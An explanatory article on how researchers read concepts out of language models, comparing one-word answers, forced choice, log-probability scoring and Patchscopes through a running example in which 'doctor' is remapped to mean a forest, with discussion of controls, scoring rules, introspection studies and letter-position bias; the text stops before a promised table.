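# Reading out the concept a language model has internally represented: one-word answers, forced choice, log-probability and Patchscopes

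## What does it mean to read a concept out of a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, called the context or prompt, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The context can change what a familiar word refers to, as with code words and nicknames, and models follow such shifts to some degree. An observer may then want to know whether the model now connects the word with its usual concept, the new one, or a mixture of both. A readout is any procedure that turns the model's internal state or behaviour into a statement about which concept it represents. A researcher can ask the model for one word, offer it a choice of candidates, measure the probability it gives to the expected word, or decode one of its internal vectors with a method called Patchscopes. These procedures measure different things because of what happens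 inside the model between the text and the answer.

### From text to word scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The splits can look odd to people. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that shows non-experts the inside of a model.

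Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector step by step. The vector at one token and one layer is a hidden state. Every layer makes two additions to it: attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms what the position already holds. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update in one line, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$:

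$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the hidden state at a word in the middle of a paragraph does not depend on anything after that word.

At the end of the stack the model normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of scores, the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, then

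$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

For example, a model with a three-word vocabulary might assign logits of 4 to "forest", 3 to "hospital" and 1 to "river". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Their natural logarithms, called log-probabilities, are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35, and values closer to zero mean more probable words. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the product of token probabilities for a multi-token word into a sum. They also preserve the differences between logits. "Forest" is 1 higher than "hospital" in both logit and log-probability, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable.

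Researchers can read a hidden state before the last layer by using a lens, which projects the state onto the vocabulary and ranks the words by score. The simplest one, the logit lens, applies the unembedding step early. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a lens applied to the layer-20 state at "Tower", in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Unlike a lens, patching changes the model's computation, by replacing a hidden state in one run with a state from another. When Lincroft and colleagues moved the "Tower" state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that the state was enough to change the answer in that setting, which the ranking alone could not show. Later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first in a middle layer, and information the model relies on may never appear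 as a top-ranked word.

### When "doctor" means a forest

Suppose a context makes the word "doctor" stand for a forest. "Doctor" is the remapped word, "forest" is the target concept, and the link between them is a concept mapping. "Hospital" is a distractor, a wrong candidate related to the ordinary meaning of "doctor" that a model would tend to choose if it ignored the context.

The context can set up this mapping with a definition: "In this text, 'doctor' means 'forest'. The doctor begins behind the last houses of the village." It can also convey the meaning through usage alone, without the word "forest": "The doctor begins behind the last houses of the village. Moss covers its floor, deer sleep in it, and in October the whole doctor turns yellow. Last year loggers cut down a third of it."

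The definition makes scoring easy and interpretation hard. If someone asks what "doctor" refers to, the model can find the earlier "doctor", skip over "means" and repeat the next word. The same trick would work for "doctor means blick", where there is no concept to represent. Even without such a lookup, a word that has already occurred in a prompt tends to become more probable later on, an effect that researchers call contextual entrainment. The usage version offers no "forest" to copy, and the model has to get there from the moss, the deer and the loggers. (It might still get there by association with those clues, without connecting any of them to "doctor", which is one reason why experiments need control conditions.)

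A related experiment suggests that the usage version may also be much harder for a model to pick up. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, on 870 ordered word pairs. In the paper's example, a definition told the model to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the model then had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over the pairs, the definition raised the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the ordinary completion ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. Without a definition, a single sentence that used "letter" in the new sense, as something that eats crumbs, barely raised the probability of "letter" and instead raised that of "mouse" by 5 percentage points.

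Entrainment alone cannot explain the effect of the definition, since both words occur in it and only one of them gained. But a rule for swapping words could explain it without any change in what "letter" means to the model. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this, since their instruction was about interpretation and their task measured which word the model produces. The task also runs in the opposite direction from asking what "doctor" refers to, because it checks whether the remapped word appears where the target concept belongs.

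The definition was also fragile. One later sentence that called the mouse a mouse flipped the preference back, so an accidental use of "forest" in its plain sense could undo the mapping in the doctor text. These results come from one model and single sentences of usage. A longer passage may well succeed where one sentence failed, but its writer has to check that the model adopted the mapping.

### Determined, decodable, used

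The statement that a model "represents the doctor as a forest" can carry three separate claims.

One claim is that the context determines the concept. This claim is about the text, so careful human readers can test it without a model, by seeing whether they all settle on "forest" or some say "park" or "orchard". Parks also have moss and deer, but the loggers make a park less likely. If readers divide between "forest" and "woodland", a model that answers "woodland" has made no mistake, and a low score for "forest" reflects the ambiguity of the passage more than it reflects the model.

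Another is that the concept is decodable, meaning that some readout can recover it from the model's states, whether or not the model uses it. Whether a concept is decodable depends on the readout, so a report that it is decodable means little unless it names the decoder. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines use the word "representation", distinguishes states that merely carry information from states that hold it in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina carry an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further to make that identity explicit. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful decoder could combine traces of moss and deer in a hidden state from the doctor passage and draw the conclusion itself.

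The strongest claim is that the model uses the concept to produce its answers. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that this claim needs its own evidence, most commonly from removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected.

A model can fail to use information that is decodable from its hidden states. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave models long sequences of ordinary words, produced by a random walk over a hidden grid in which every word named one cell. After enough text, the hidden states of the words came to mirror the grid, so the context had given the words a new, measurable meaning. The models then saw a few examples of a rule, such as "two steps down", and had to apply it to a new word. On a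 four-by-four grid, the open-weight models (those with downloadable weights) scored roughly 40%. Choosing randomly among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33% on the one-step rule. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models passed 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert when a readout can recover it but it plays no causal part in the response.

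Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar split in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, using prompts about gambling and investment. They computed a direction in the hidden states that separated gains and losses still on paper from those already settled, and it also worked on new prompts. They then pushed the states along this direction while the model chose its wagers. The median change in the wager was zero at all five strengths they tried, including one in the reverse direction. This doesn't prove that the model ignores the distinction, since it may use the information through a different direction or layer, but it does show that being able to read a distinction from the hidden states isn't enough to conclude that the model uses it there.

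A readout can also miss a concept that the model uses, so an unsuccessful readout is poor evidence that the concept is absent. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that patching certain middle-layer states in image models that count objects flipped the predicted count, although probes (small classifiers trained on hidden states) recovered little count information from those states.

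The result of a reading can also depend on which token it is taken from. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied prompts that teach a task, such as finding antonyms, through examples. They could decode the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but the states that could transfer it to a fresh prompt formed only at certain tokens, notably the colon just before an answer. In the running example, a reading can succeed at "doctor" and fail just before the answer, or the reverse.

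### Four readouts compared

In one-word identification, a researcher asks the model to name, in a single word, what "doctor" refers to. In forced choice, the researcher gives the model a fixed list, such as "forest", "hospital" and "river", and asks it to pick the referent. To measure the target log-probability, the researcher appends an unfinished probe sentence, such as "In this passage, the word 'doctor' refers to a", and records the log-probability of "forest" as the next word. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt, the inspection prompt, and lets a model continue it so that the continuation describes the state.

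| Readout | Access needed | Are candidates supplied? | What it returns | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word identification | Text | No | One word, such as "forest" or "hospital" | Decodable, once someone asks; with the usage version, also a hint that the context determines the concept |
| Forced choice | Text | Yes, and the model sees them | One item from the list | Decodable, relative to the other items on the list |
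| Target log-probability | Output probabilities | The researcher chooses the word to score; the model need not see it | A number, such as −0.35 (invented) | Decodable, as a matter of degree |
| Patchscopes | Hidden states, to read and to overwrite | No | A free continuation in words | Decodable from one state, at one token and layer |

No row in the table fully supports the claim that the model uses the concept. A model that answers "forest" has used something to produce that answer, but the question asked for the concept's name, so the answer doesn't show whether the concept also guides the model's reply to "Could a child get lost in the doctor?" Testing that requires a downstream task, one whose correct answer depends on the concept without asking for its name. Testing whether a particular hidden state drives the reply also requires intervening on that state.

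### What the question itself adds

One-word identification, forced choice and the target log-probability all add new text to the model's input. Attention at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so a question after the passage cannot change the hidden states at "doctor". However, the model can draw on the whole passage and do further computation while processing the question. If it answers "forest", it may have linked "doctor" to forests while processing the passage, or it may have stored the moss, the deer and the loggers separately and combined them only when processing the question.

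*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that did something like the latter. It stored the details of a story with their places in the text and looked up the answer after the question arrived. In each story, two characters each filled a container with a drink, and the question was what one of them believed a container held. In 80 such cases, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token before the answer in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and replaced it with the state from a parallel story. When they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model named the other drink in the original story, so the state at those layers held a pointer to a place in the text. The model named the drink from the parallel story only when they replaced the state beyond layer 56.

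In those stories the right drink appeared in the text, whereas a model that reads the usage version must produce a word it has not seen. The result therefore shows only that an answer can form late, not how often this happens with remapped words. A probe sentence carries the same risk as a question, since "the word 'doctor' refers to a" also asks for the referent. Putting the question before the passage is worse for studying ordinary reading, because every later hidden state, including those at "doctor", can then depend on the question.

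Patchscopes avoids part of this problem. The researcher can take the state at "doctor" from a run that contains no question and insert it into the inspection prompt, where the model can no longer attend to the original text about the deer and the loggers. But the layers above the point of insertion keep computing, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that they can add information. If the continuation reads "forest", those layers helped decode the concept from the state, which may not have contained it in finished form.

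## What does asking the model for one word measure?

One-word identification needs only text access, so it works on commercial models whose hidden states researchers can't access. A researcher adds "In the passage above, what does the word 'doctor' refer to? Answer with one word." to the usage version of the doctor passage and records the reply. How the researcher asks the question and scores the reply can change the result a lot.

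### Asking the question

Asking what "doctor" refers to in the passage lets the model answer with either the ordinary meaning or a hidden one. "What is a doctor?" is a poor question because a model that has followed the passage perfectly could still answer "physician". "What does 'doctor' secretly stand for?" biases the answer the other way by suggesting that the word has a hidden meaning.

Wordings that look equivalent to a person can produce very different answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, a short request with no context and measured the probability of the word "apple". It was 97% for "Name a word", 21% for "Say a word" and 2.4% for "Pick a random word". The answer should vary less when the model is asked about a passage that refers to something specific, but it is still sensible to try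 several paraphrases and report the spread.

The question belongs after the passage, since a question placed first could change the hidden states at "doctor". Some researchers also put a few solved examples at the start to show a small model the answer format. In the running example, if these explain that "piano" refers to a river and "candle" to a bridge, they also teach the model to expect odd meanings. Models that write out their reasoning before answering raise a similar problem, because their one word can sum up a long inference that began with the question. Lederman and Mahowald switched off the reasoning mode in Qwen3.

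The researcher must also choose how to turn the model's probabilities into an answer. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws tokens at random, with a temperature $T$ that controls how strongly the draw favours the top candidates:

$$p_T(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

In the earlier example with a three-word vocabulary, "forest" has probability 0.705 and "hospital" 0.260 at temperature 1, compared with 0.879 and 0.119 at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding always returns "forest", so its output doesn't show that "hospital" has about a quarter of the probability at temperature 1. Two studies that sample at different temperatures can therefore report different success rates for the same model in the same state. With enough samples at temperature 1, the word frequencies approach the model's probabilities, which can be calculated directly from the target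 log-probability.

### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers the question ten times at temperature 1, giving "forest" four times and "woods", "trees" and "physician" twice each. Its result then depends on how the answers are scored.

| Scoring rule | Answers it accepts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | "forest" | 4 of 10 |
| Synonym list | "forest", "woods" | 6 of 10 |
| Lenient grading model | "forest", "woods", "trees" | 8 of 10 |

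Exact match requires no judgement, but it marks "physician" wrong just as it does "woods". A synonym list fixes this if the researcher writes it before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the researcher may be tempted to add whatever the model produced. In *Before the Word*, a study of objects that models fail to name, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) gave each object a list of synonyms and froze the lists before the main measurements. For the doctor passage, a good list would be the words that human readers use for the referent.

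A grading model is a second language model that compares each answer with the target. It can handle answers missing from a list of accepted ones, such as "a big wood", but it makes errors of its own. Lederman and Mahowald had Claude 3 Haiku grade their models' replies with instructions to be "extremely lenient", and found it sometimes too permissive. To compare how often a concept came up under two conditions, they used string matching instead. A sample of a grader's verdicts is worth checking by hand, particularly borderline ones like "trees".

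Counting each kind of wrong answer separately shows differences that a single percentage would hide. "Physician" suggests that the model kept to the ordinary meaning. "Trees" suggests that it picked up something from the passage but named a part of the forest, or a word associated with moss and deer.

Ten answers are also too few for a precise estimate. With four successes in ten, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 69%. More samples would narrow that range, but only for this passage. The researcher needs more passages and word pairs to learn whether the model picks up remapped words in general.

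### A right answer for the wrong reason

Copying is the easiest shortcut to detect. The "blick" definition is the control. If the model names "blick" as readily as "forest", the definition version mostly measures copying. The usage version is safer, but the target word can still appear by accident, perhaps as "forester". Cárdenas Piepereit checked for this with a string search and found no object's name in the specially written descriptions, but one in a dictionary gloss.

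It is harder to rule out that the answer comes from the topic alone. A passage full of moss, deer and loggers makes "forest" a likely answer to almost any question about it. One control keeps the clues but restores the word's ordinary meaning: "The doctor lives behind the last houses of the village. Moss covers her floor, deer sleep in her garden, and in October all the leaves there turn yellow." If the model still answers that "doctor" refers to a forest, the answer comes from the topic. A stronger design remaps two words in one passage, so that "doctor" stands for a forest and "violin" for a river, and swaps the two meanings in half of the copies. A model that uses only the topic will match the words to the right meanings about half the time.

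Neither control shows whether the model made the connection while reading or only when asked. Rewording the question can't resolve this, because any wording could prompt the model to work out the referent.

### When the name does not come

If the model never says "forest", its internal states may lack the concept, or it may represent the concept but fail to find the word. Cárdenas Piepereit tried to separate these cases by asking three small open-weight models to name 200 objects from descriptions that left out the name. Qwen2-0.5B named 30, SmolLM2-1.7B 148 and Phi-3-mini 138. In a separate test, the models saw an object's name and had to pick its description from a few candidates. They chose correctly for 65, 33 and 39, respectively, of the objects they had failed to name.

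The study then looked for the missing names in the hidden states. It gave each model a description followed by "This object is called", took the state at "called", and ranked the target name against ten control names by how close each name's own state was to it. The score was the reciprocal rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on), which would average about 0.27 by chance. At the best layer, the average over all 200 objects was 0.76 in Qwen2, 0.90 in SmolLM2 and 0.91 in Phi-3. In all three models, the scores for unnamed objects did not differ significantly from those for the similar named objects they were matched with.

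A second measure did find a difference. Cárdenas Piepereit copied the hidden states of a whole description into a prompt that had meaningless filler in place of the description, and measured how much this raised the log-probability of the object's name compared with copying states from unrelated descriptions. For unnamed objects the gain was 1.5 to 2.5 units smaller, so the relative boost to the name was about 5 to 12 times weaker. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that name information is reduced in these cases, but not absent.

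This evidence is suggestive but not strong. There were only 15, 30 and 34 matched pairs. Copying all the states of a description comes close to transplanting the description itself, and copying just the state at "called" halfway through the network had little effect. A Patchscopes readout in the same study stayed near chance. AI agents wrote the items, ran the experiments and drafted the paper, and the pre-registration was an internal document. It is still plausible that when a model fails to name a concept, we should lower our estimate of how clearly it represents that concept, but not to zero. The doctor passage also uses a familiar word with a strong meaning of its own, an obstacle these descriptions lacked.

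The study also found that, three quarters of the way through Phi-3, states from an object's own description raised the probability of its name by only 0.03 units more than states from the description of a closely related object, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. At that depth, the states may have carried the object's category more than its identity. A model that answers "trees" or "nature" may likewise be correctly reporting a coarse representation, in which case the error lies in the representation rather than in the search for a name.

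### More information than the answer contains

A model can fail to name a concept for lack of a word, but its answers can also fail to reflect what its hidden states encode when it only has to choose a label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, studied which words a reader stresses when reading a sentence aloud, using audiobook recordings in which software had assigned every word one of three levels of emphasis. They prompted Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model, for these labels and also trained a linear probe to predict them from its hidden states.

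| Method | Accuracy on three levels |
|---|---|
| Each word's most common label in the training data | 62.0% |
| Prompting, no examples | 58.6% |
| Prompting, 500 examples | 62.0% |
| Linear probe, word embeddings without context | 62.9% |
| Linear probe, best layer | 66.7% |

The probe could have learned the task from its large labelled data set, whereas the model saw at most 500 examples. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained the same probe on the model's embeddings, where each word appears without its context. The probe scored 3.8 points higher at the best layer than on the embeddings, and that gain must come from something the model computed from the sentence. They also tried to improve the prompted answers. Recalibrating the model's label probabilities raised its accuracy only from 62.0% to 62.3%, and asking which words would be "longest and loudest", instead of which were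 prominent, did not help either.

The model's answers did carry some of the contextual information, though less than the probe's scores did. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took words that readers stress in some sentences and not in others, and measured how often a stressed occurrence scored higher than an unstressed one. Chance is 0.5. The model prompted with 500 examples reached 0.63, the probe 0.69 and the probe without context 0.52.

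The gap is harder to interpret. The labels come from one reader's voice, and two readers of the same text agree on only 64% of them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the most likely explanation is that the prompted model gives a plausible reading of the sentence, which may differ from the recorded one. The scoring would then reject a reasonable answer, as an exact-match rule does when it marks "woodland" wrong. They also use "represented" only to mean decodable by a linear classifier. A poor score on one-word identification therefore shows how the model answered one question under one scoring rule, and is much weaker evidence about what its states contain.

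### Naming concepts that are not in the text

All these tasks give the model text from which it can work out an answer. Concept injection removes that help. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activations while it processed "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average over other words. This left a vector $v_c$ for the concept $c$. While the model processed an unrelated prompt, Lindsey added the vector to its hidden states at one layer, with a strength $\alpha$:

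$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_c$$

The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials.

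Requiring the model to report the thought first matters because an injected vector can push a word into the answer on its own. In Lindsey's example, a model begins "I am thinking about" and completes the sentence with "love" because someone has stimulated that word. The answer is accurate, but the model need not have registered its own state beforehand. One-word identification raises the same concern, since moss and deer alone may push "forest" into the answer. Scoring only whether the model reports a thought can also miss the concept's influence on the reply. After an injection of "ocean", Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

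Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found that models can detect an injection without correctly naming the concept. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies at the most favourable layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models could read the content of the injection, one would expect related mistakes, such as "lake" for "ocean", but they gave common, concrete words instead.

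Two further experiments support this. When Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the model's earlier turn in place of "Ok", correct naming rose more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the models mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct naming therefore seems to depend a good deal on continuing the injection while the model writes. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply, and correct ones after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. A one-word format would favour the default guess that comes early. It is uncertain how far this applies when the model reads a passage without any injection, but it is a reason to compare one-word answers with longer ones.

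A model's answers about whether it detects an injected thought can also be biased towards yes. In one setting where control questions largely supported Qwen's reports of injected thoughts, the model also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain the whole effect.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided both names and graders. Their prompt listed ten words with labels. They injected a concept vector at one of the ten, or at none, and the model had to give the label of the affected position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer. Averaged over six sets of labels, Qwen3-4B found the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama-3.1-8B in 44% and Gemma-3-12B in 66%, against 10% for a random guess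 among the positions. (They had selected the concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so an average concept would do worse.)

An out-of-place word or a large disturbance was rarely enough for the models to pick out the affected position. Zou and colleagues tested the effect of an out-of-place word by injecting nothing and replacing one of the ten words with the name of the concept or a random word. The models picked out the replaced position in only 0.87% to 11.13% of trials, depending on the model, the labels and the kind of word. They did no better with injected random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors, at 0.84% for Qwen, 6.71% for Llama and 0% for Gemma.

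Zou and colleagues take the second control as evidence that detection is not a generic response to any disturbance. This is in some tension with Lederman and Mahowald, who describe detection as largely insensitive to content. Both results can hold if models respond to directions that resemble concepts but have little access to which concept it is. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Zou and colleagues never asked the models to name the concept.

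Their study also suggests how a model can fail to report information that is present. They identified 32 attention heads in the middle layers that influence whether a model reports any position, and one or two heads in a later layer that influence which position it reports. When they reset those 32 heads to their values from a run without an injection, the models mostly answered "none", even if the later heads still carried the location. Something similar could happen with names, but none of these studies has shown it for a remapped word.

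### Does the model know its own state best?

One reply to these doubts is that a model has privileged access to its states. Perhaps its account of what "doctor" means to it should outrank any outside decoder, just as a person can report a thought that no observer could infer. The injection studies give this some support, because the text stays the same and gives an outside reader no evidence of the change. But they mainly support the claim that a model can notice that something has changed. Its access to the content looks much weaker, at least without special training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers used light fine-tuning to raise correct naming to 71.2% on concepts outside the training set. Training can therefore improve self-reports a great deal, but a model trained to give them needs checking like any other trained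 decoder.

The case for privileged access is even weaker in the doctor passage, because all the clues are in the text. A second model, or a person, can read about the moss and the loggers and answer "forest" too. If they name the referent as reliably as the first model does, the first model's answer is good evidence about the passage but not evidence of special access to its own states. A self-report would be stronger evidence of such access if it tracked a change in the model's state while the text stayed the same, because an outside reader could not have predicted that from the passage.

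## What does a forced choice between candidate concepts measure?

A researcher can turn the doctor question into a forced choice by adding a list of candidates: "In the passage above, what does 'doctor' refer to? A. forest, B. hospital, C. river, D. school. Answer with one letter." This makes scoring easy because there are no synonyms or borderline answers to judge. A model that can't come up with the word "forest" may also still pick it from the list. But the result now depends on the other candidates, the order of the options and the letters assigned to them.

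### Recording the choice

The most direct method is to let the model write its answer. This needs only text access and a rule for replies that contain no letter or more than one. A researcher with access to probabilities can instead pick whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" is most probable as the first token of the answer. This always produces a choice, even when the model would have written "None of these fit". Another method drops the letters and computes the probability of each candidate's text, with a correction for length, because longer and rarer words tend to score lower.

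A model's first-token choice, the option whose label is most probable as the first token of its answer, can differ from the option it chooses in its written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the two often differed in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. First-token choices were also more sensitive to the prompt format than written answers, and favoured particular letters more. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), argues that first-token scores understate how robustly these models choose. Anyone who relies on first-token probabilities should compare them with written answers on a sample of passages.

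### Chance and distractors

A model that guesses uniformly at random among $K$ candidates is right $1/K$ of the time. With four candidates and 20 passages, it would get five right on average, and nine or more about 4% of the time.

However, a model without the concept mapping may not guess evenly. It will pick "hospital" every time and score 0% if it uses the ordinary meaning of "doctor", or pick "forest" every time and score 100% if it goes by the topic of the passage. A measured baseline is therefore more useful than $1/K$. The researcher can offer the same list with no passage, and again after the control passage, in which "doctor" keeps its ordinary meaning. The model has to pick "forest" more often after the usage version than in either of these baselines.

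The distractors determine how detailed the model's representation must be for it to choose correctly. A vague representation of woodland is enough to choose "forest" over "hospital", "river" and "school", but choosing it over "park", "orchard" and "meadow" requires details such as the loggers. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) drew distractors at random for a task about opposites. In one item, the correct answer is the opposite of "unveil", and the options are "optional", "mild", "con" and "conceal". Only "conceal" has much to do with unveiling, so a model could choose it without working out that the task is about opposites.

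The list also needs distractors that a model can't eliminate from the passage's topic alone. If the passage also uses "violin" to mean a river, as in the two-word design, the list should include both "forest" and "river".

### Recognising a concept that the list supplies

Psychologists distinguish between recall (producing an item from memory) and recognition (picking it out when it appears). One-word identification is closer to recall, and forced choice is closer to recognition. Recognition is usually easier, so a model that writes "trees" when asked for one word may well choose "forest" from a list. That choice doesn't show that the model had lacked only the name, because a model with only a coarse idea of vegetation could also choose "forest" as the nearest candidate.

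The list of options may even supply the concept. When the model processes the word "forest" in option A, attention can bring in the moss, the deer and the loggers from the passage, and the model can work out how well they fit with "forest". It can do the same for "hospital", which they fit badly. The model can then answer correctly by comparing the fit of the four options, even if it did not connect "doctor" to forests while reading the passage.

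An option such as "none of these" gives the model a way to answer when it has found no referent, but the model can still make the connection while reading the list. Forced choice is therefore better for comparing conditions, such as the usage version and its control, than for showing that the model had the concept before it read the list.

### Favourite letters

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, showed that a model's accuracy can depend heavily on which letter labels the correct answer. They moved every correct answer in MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, to the same letter. The accuracy of llama-30B was 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. The accuracy of GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% with D to 74.2% with C. All 20 models in the study were biased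 toward some letters, but which letters varied by model.

A model that favours A could be favouring the letter itself or whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C. In another test, they removed the letters and asked for the option's text. They measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the letters or positions that held the correct answer. GPT-3.5-turbo's bias on MMLU was 5.5 points in the usual format, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. The preference therefore came mostly from the letters. Removing them did not help every model, and it often lowered accuracy in models where the researchers had to score the option texts by probability.

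*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of the bias as well established but its direction as disputed, with some studies reporting a preference for A and others for later options. Models that write multiple-choice questions also have position biases. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), almost all models placed too few correct answers at D. If a researcher has a model write the candidate lists and doesn't shuffle the candidates, the positions where that model tends to put correct answers could match the positions the tested model tends to choose.

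### Averaging over the orders

The usual remedy is to ask the question several times with the candidates in different places. Four candidates have 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put every candidate at every letter once. Starting from the original list, the researcher repeatedly moves the last candidate to the front. These are the cyclic orders. If $p_s(j)$ is the probability of the letter that candidate $j$ carries in order $s$, the averaged score is

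$$\bar p(j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{s=0}^{K-1} p_s(j)$$

The next table applies this to the doctor passage, using invented numbers. The letter after each probability is the candidate's label in that ordering.

| Order | forest | hospital | river | school | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 (A) | 0.40 (B) | 0.08 (C) | 0.04 (D) | forest |
| 2 | 0.24 (B) | 0.29 (C) | 0.12 (D) | 0.35 (A) | school |
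| 3 | 0.10 (C) | 0.24 (D) | 0.57 (A) | 0.09 (B) | river |
| 4 | 0.06 (D) | 0.79 (A) | 0.11 (B) | 0.04 (C) | hospital |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.13 | hospital |

The model chose A every time, so a researcher who used only the first order, with "forest" at A, would wrongly report that the model identified the forest. Across orders that put each candidate at A in turn, "forest" falls to 0.22, slightly below the 0.25 expected from even guessing, and "hospital" scores highest. Apart from its preference for A, the model leans towards the ordinary meaning of "doctor".

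Averaging each option's probability over different orders can also reveal a preference for the right answer that counting choices misses. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) asked Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off, with "heat", "light", "solar" and "electrical" as options. The model answered A in all four cyclic orders, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. In the other three orders, though, "heat" kept probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while each other option had a high probability only when it was at A. "Heat" therefore has the highest average probability, but counting choices gives the model one correct answer in four, the same as guessing.

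Cyclic orders don't remove every effect of order. They mostly keep the same neighbours together, so the model can make the same choice in all four orders and still choose differently when the list is reversed. If the model only returns text, there are no probabilities to average, so the researcher has to count how often the model picks each candidate and report the spread.

### Unsure models and biased models

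Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models, or versions of models, on 12 benchmarks and separated two reasons why the letters come out uneven. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes across the cyclic orders. The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to those questions. A question with a stable answer contributes each letter exactly once, so only the flipping questions can make the overall shares uneven. This gives an exact identity:

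$$\text{SD of all letter shares} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

For example, a hypothetical model that flips on 40% of questions with a skew of 0.05 and one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.20 both have an overall unevenness of 0.02. The first often changes its answer but spreads its changing answers fairly evenly across the letters, while the second rarely changes its answer but leans heavily towards one letter when it does. Flips were more common in less accurate models and on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, which suggests that they often reflect uncertainty.

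Different corrections work for the two problems. One correction divides each letter's probability by the model's average preference for that letter, which Zheng and colleagues proposed estimating from a small sample of questions. In the doctor example, A has an average probability of 0.55 over the four orders and B has 0.21. Dividing the first row by these values gives 0.87 for "forest" and 1.90 for "hospital", so the correction changes the choice from "forest" to "hospital" without averaging. Another correction multiplies each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reversed order.

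Without correction, accuracy varied by 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter held the right answer. Dividing out the letter preference reduced this to 9.6 points, reversing the order reduced it to 8.2, and doing both reduced it to 5.3. Only reversing made answers less likely to change between orders, by about a third. Part of that drop came from questions that now got the same wrong answer in every order. Their share rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by 2.8. A consistent answer can still miss the referent, as when a model answers "hospital" in all four orders of the doctor question.

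### Do current models still have the bias?

Stronger models have less position bias, but they still have some. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test of moving all correct answers to one letter. The table gives the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters in percentage points.

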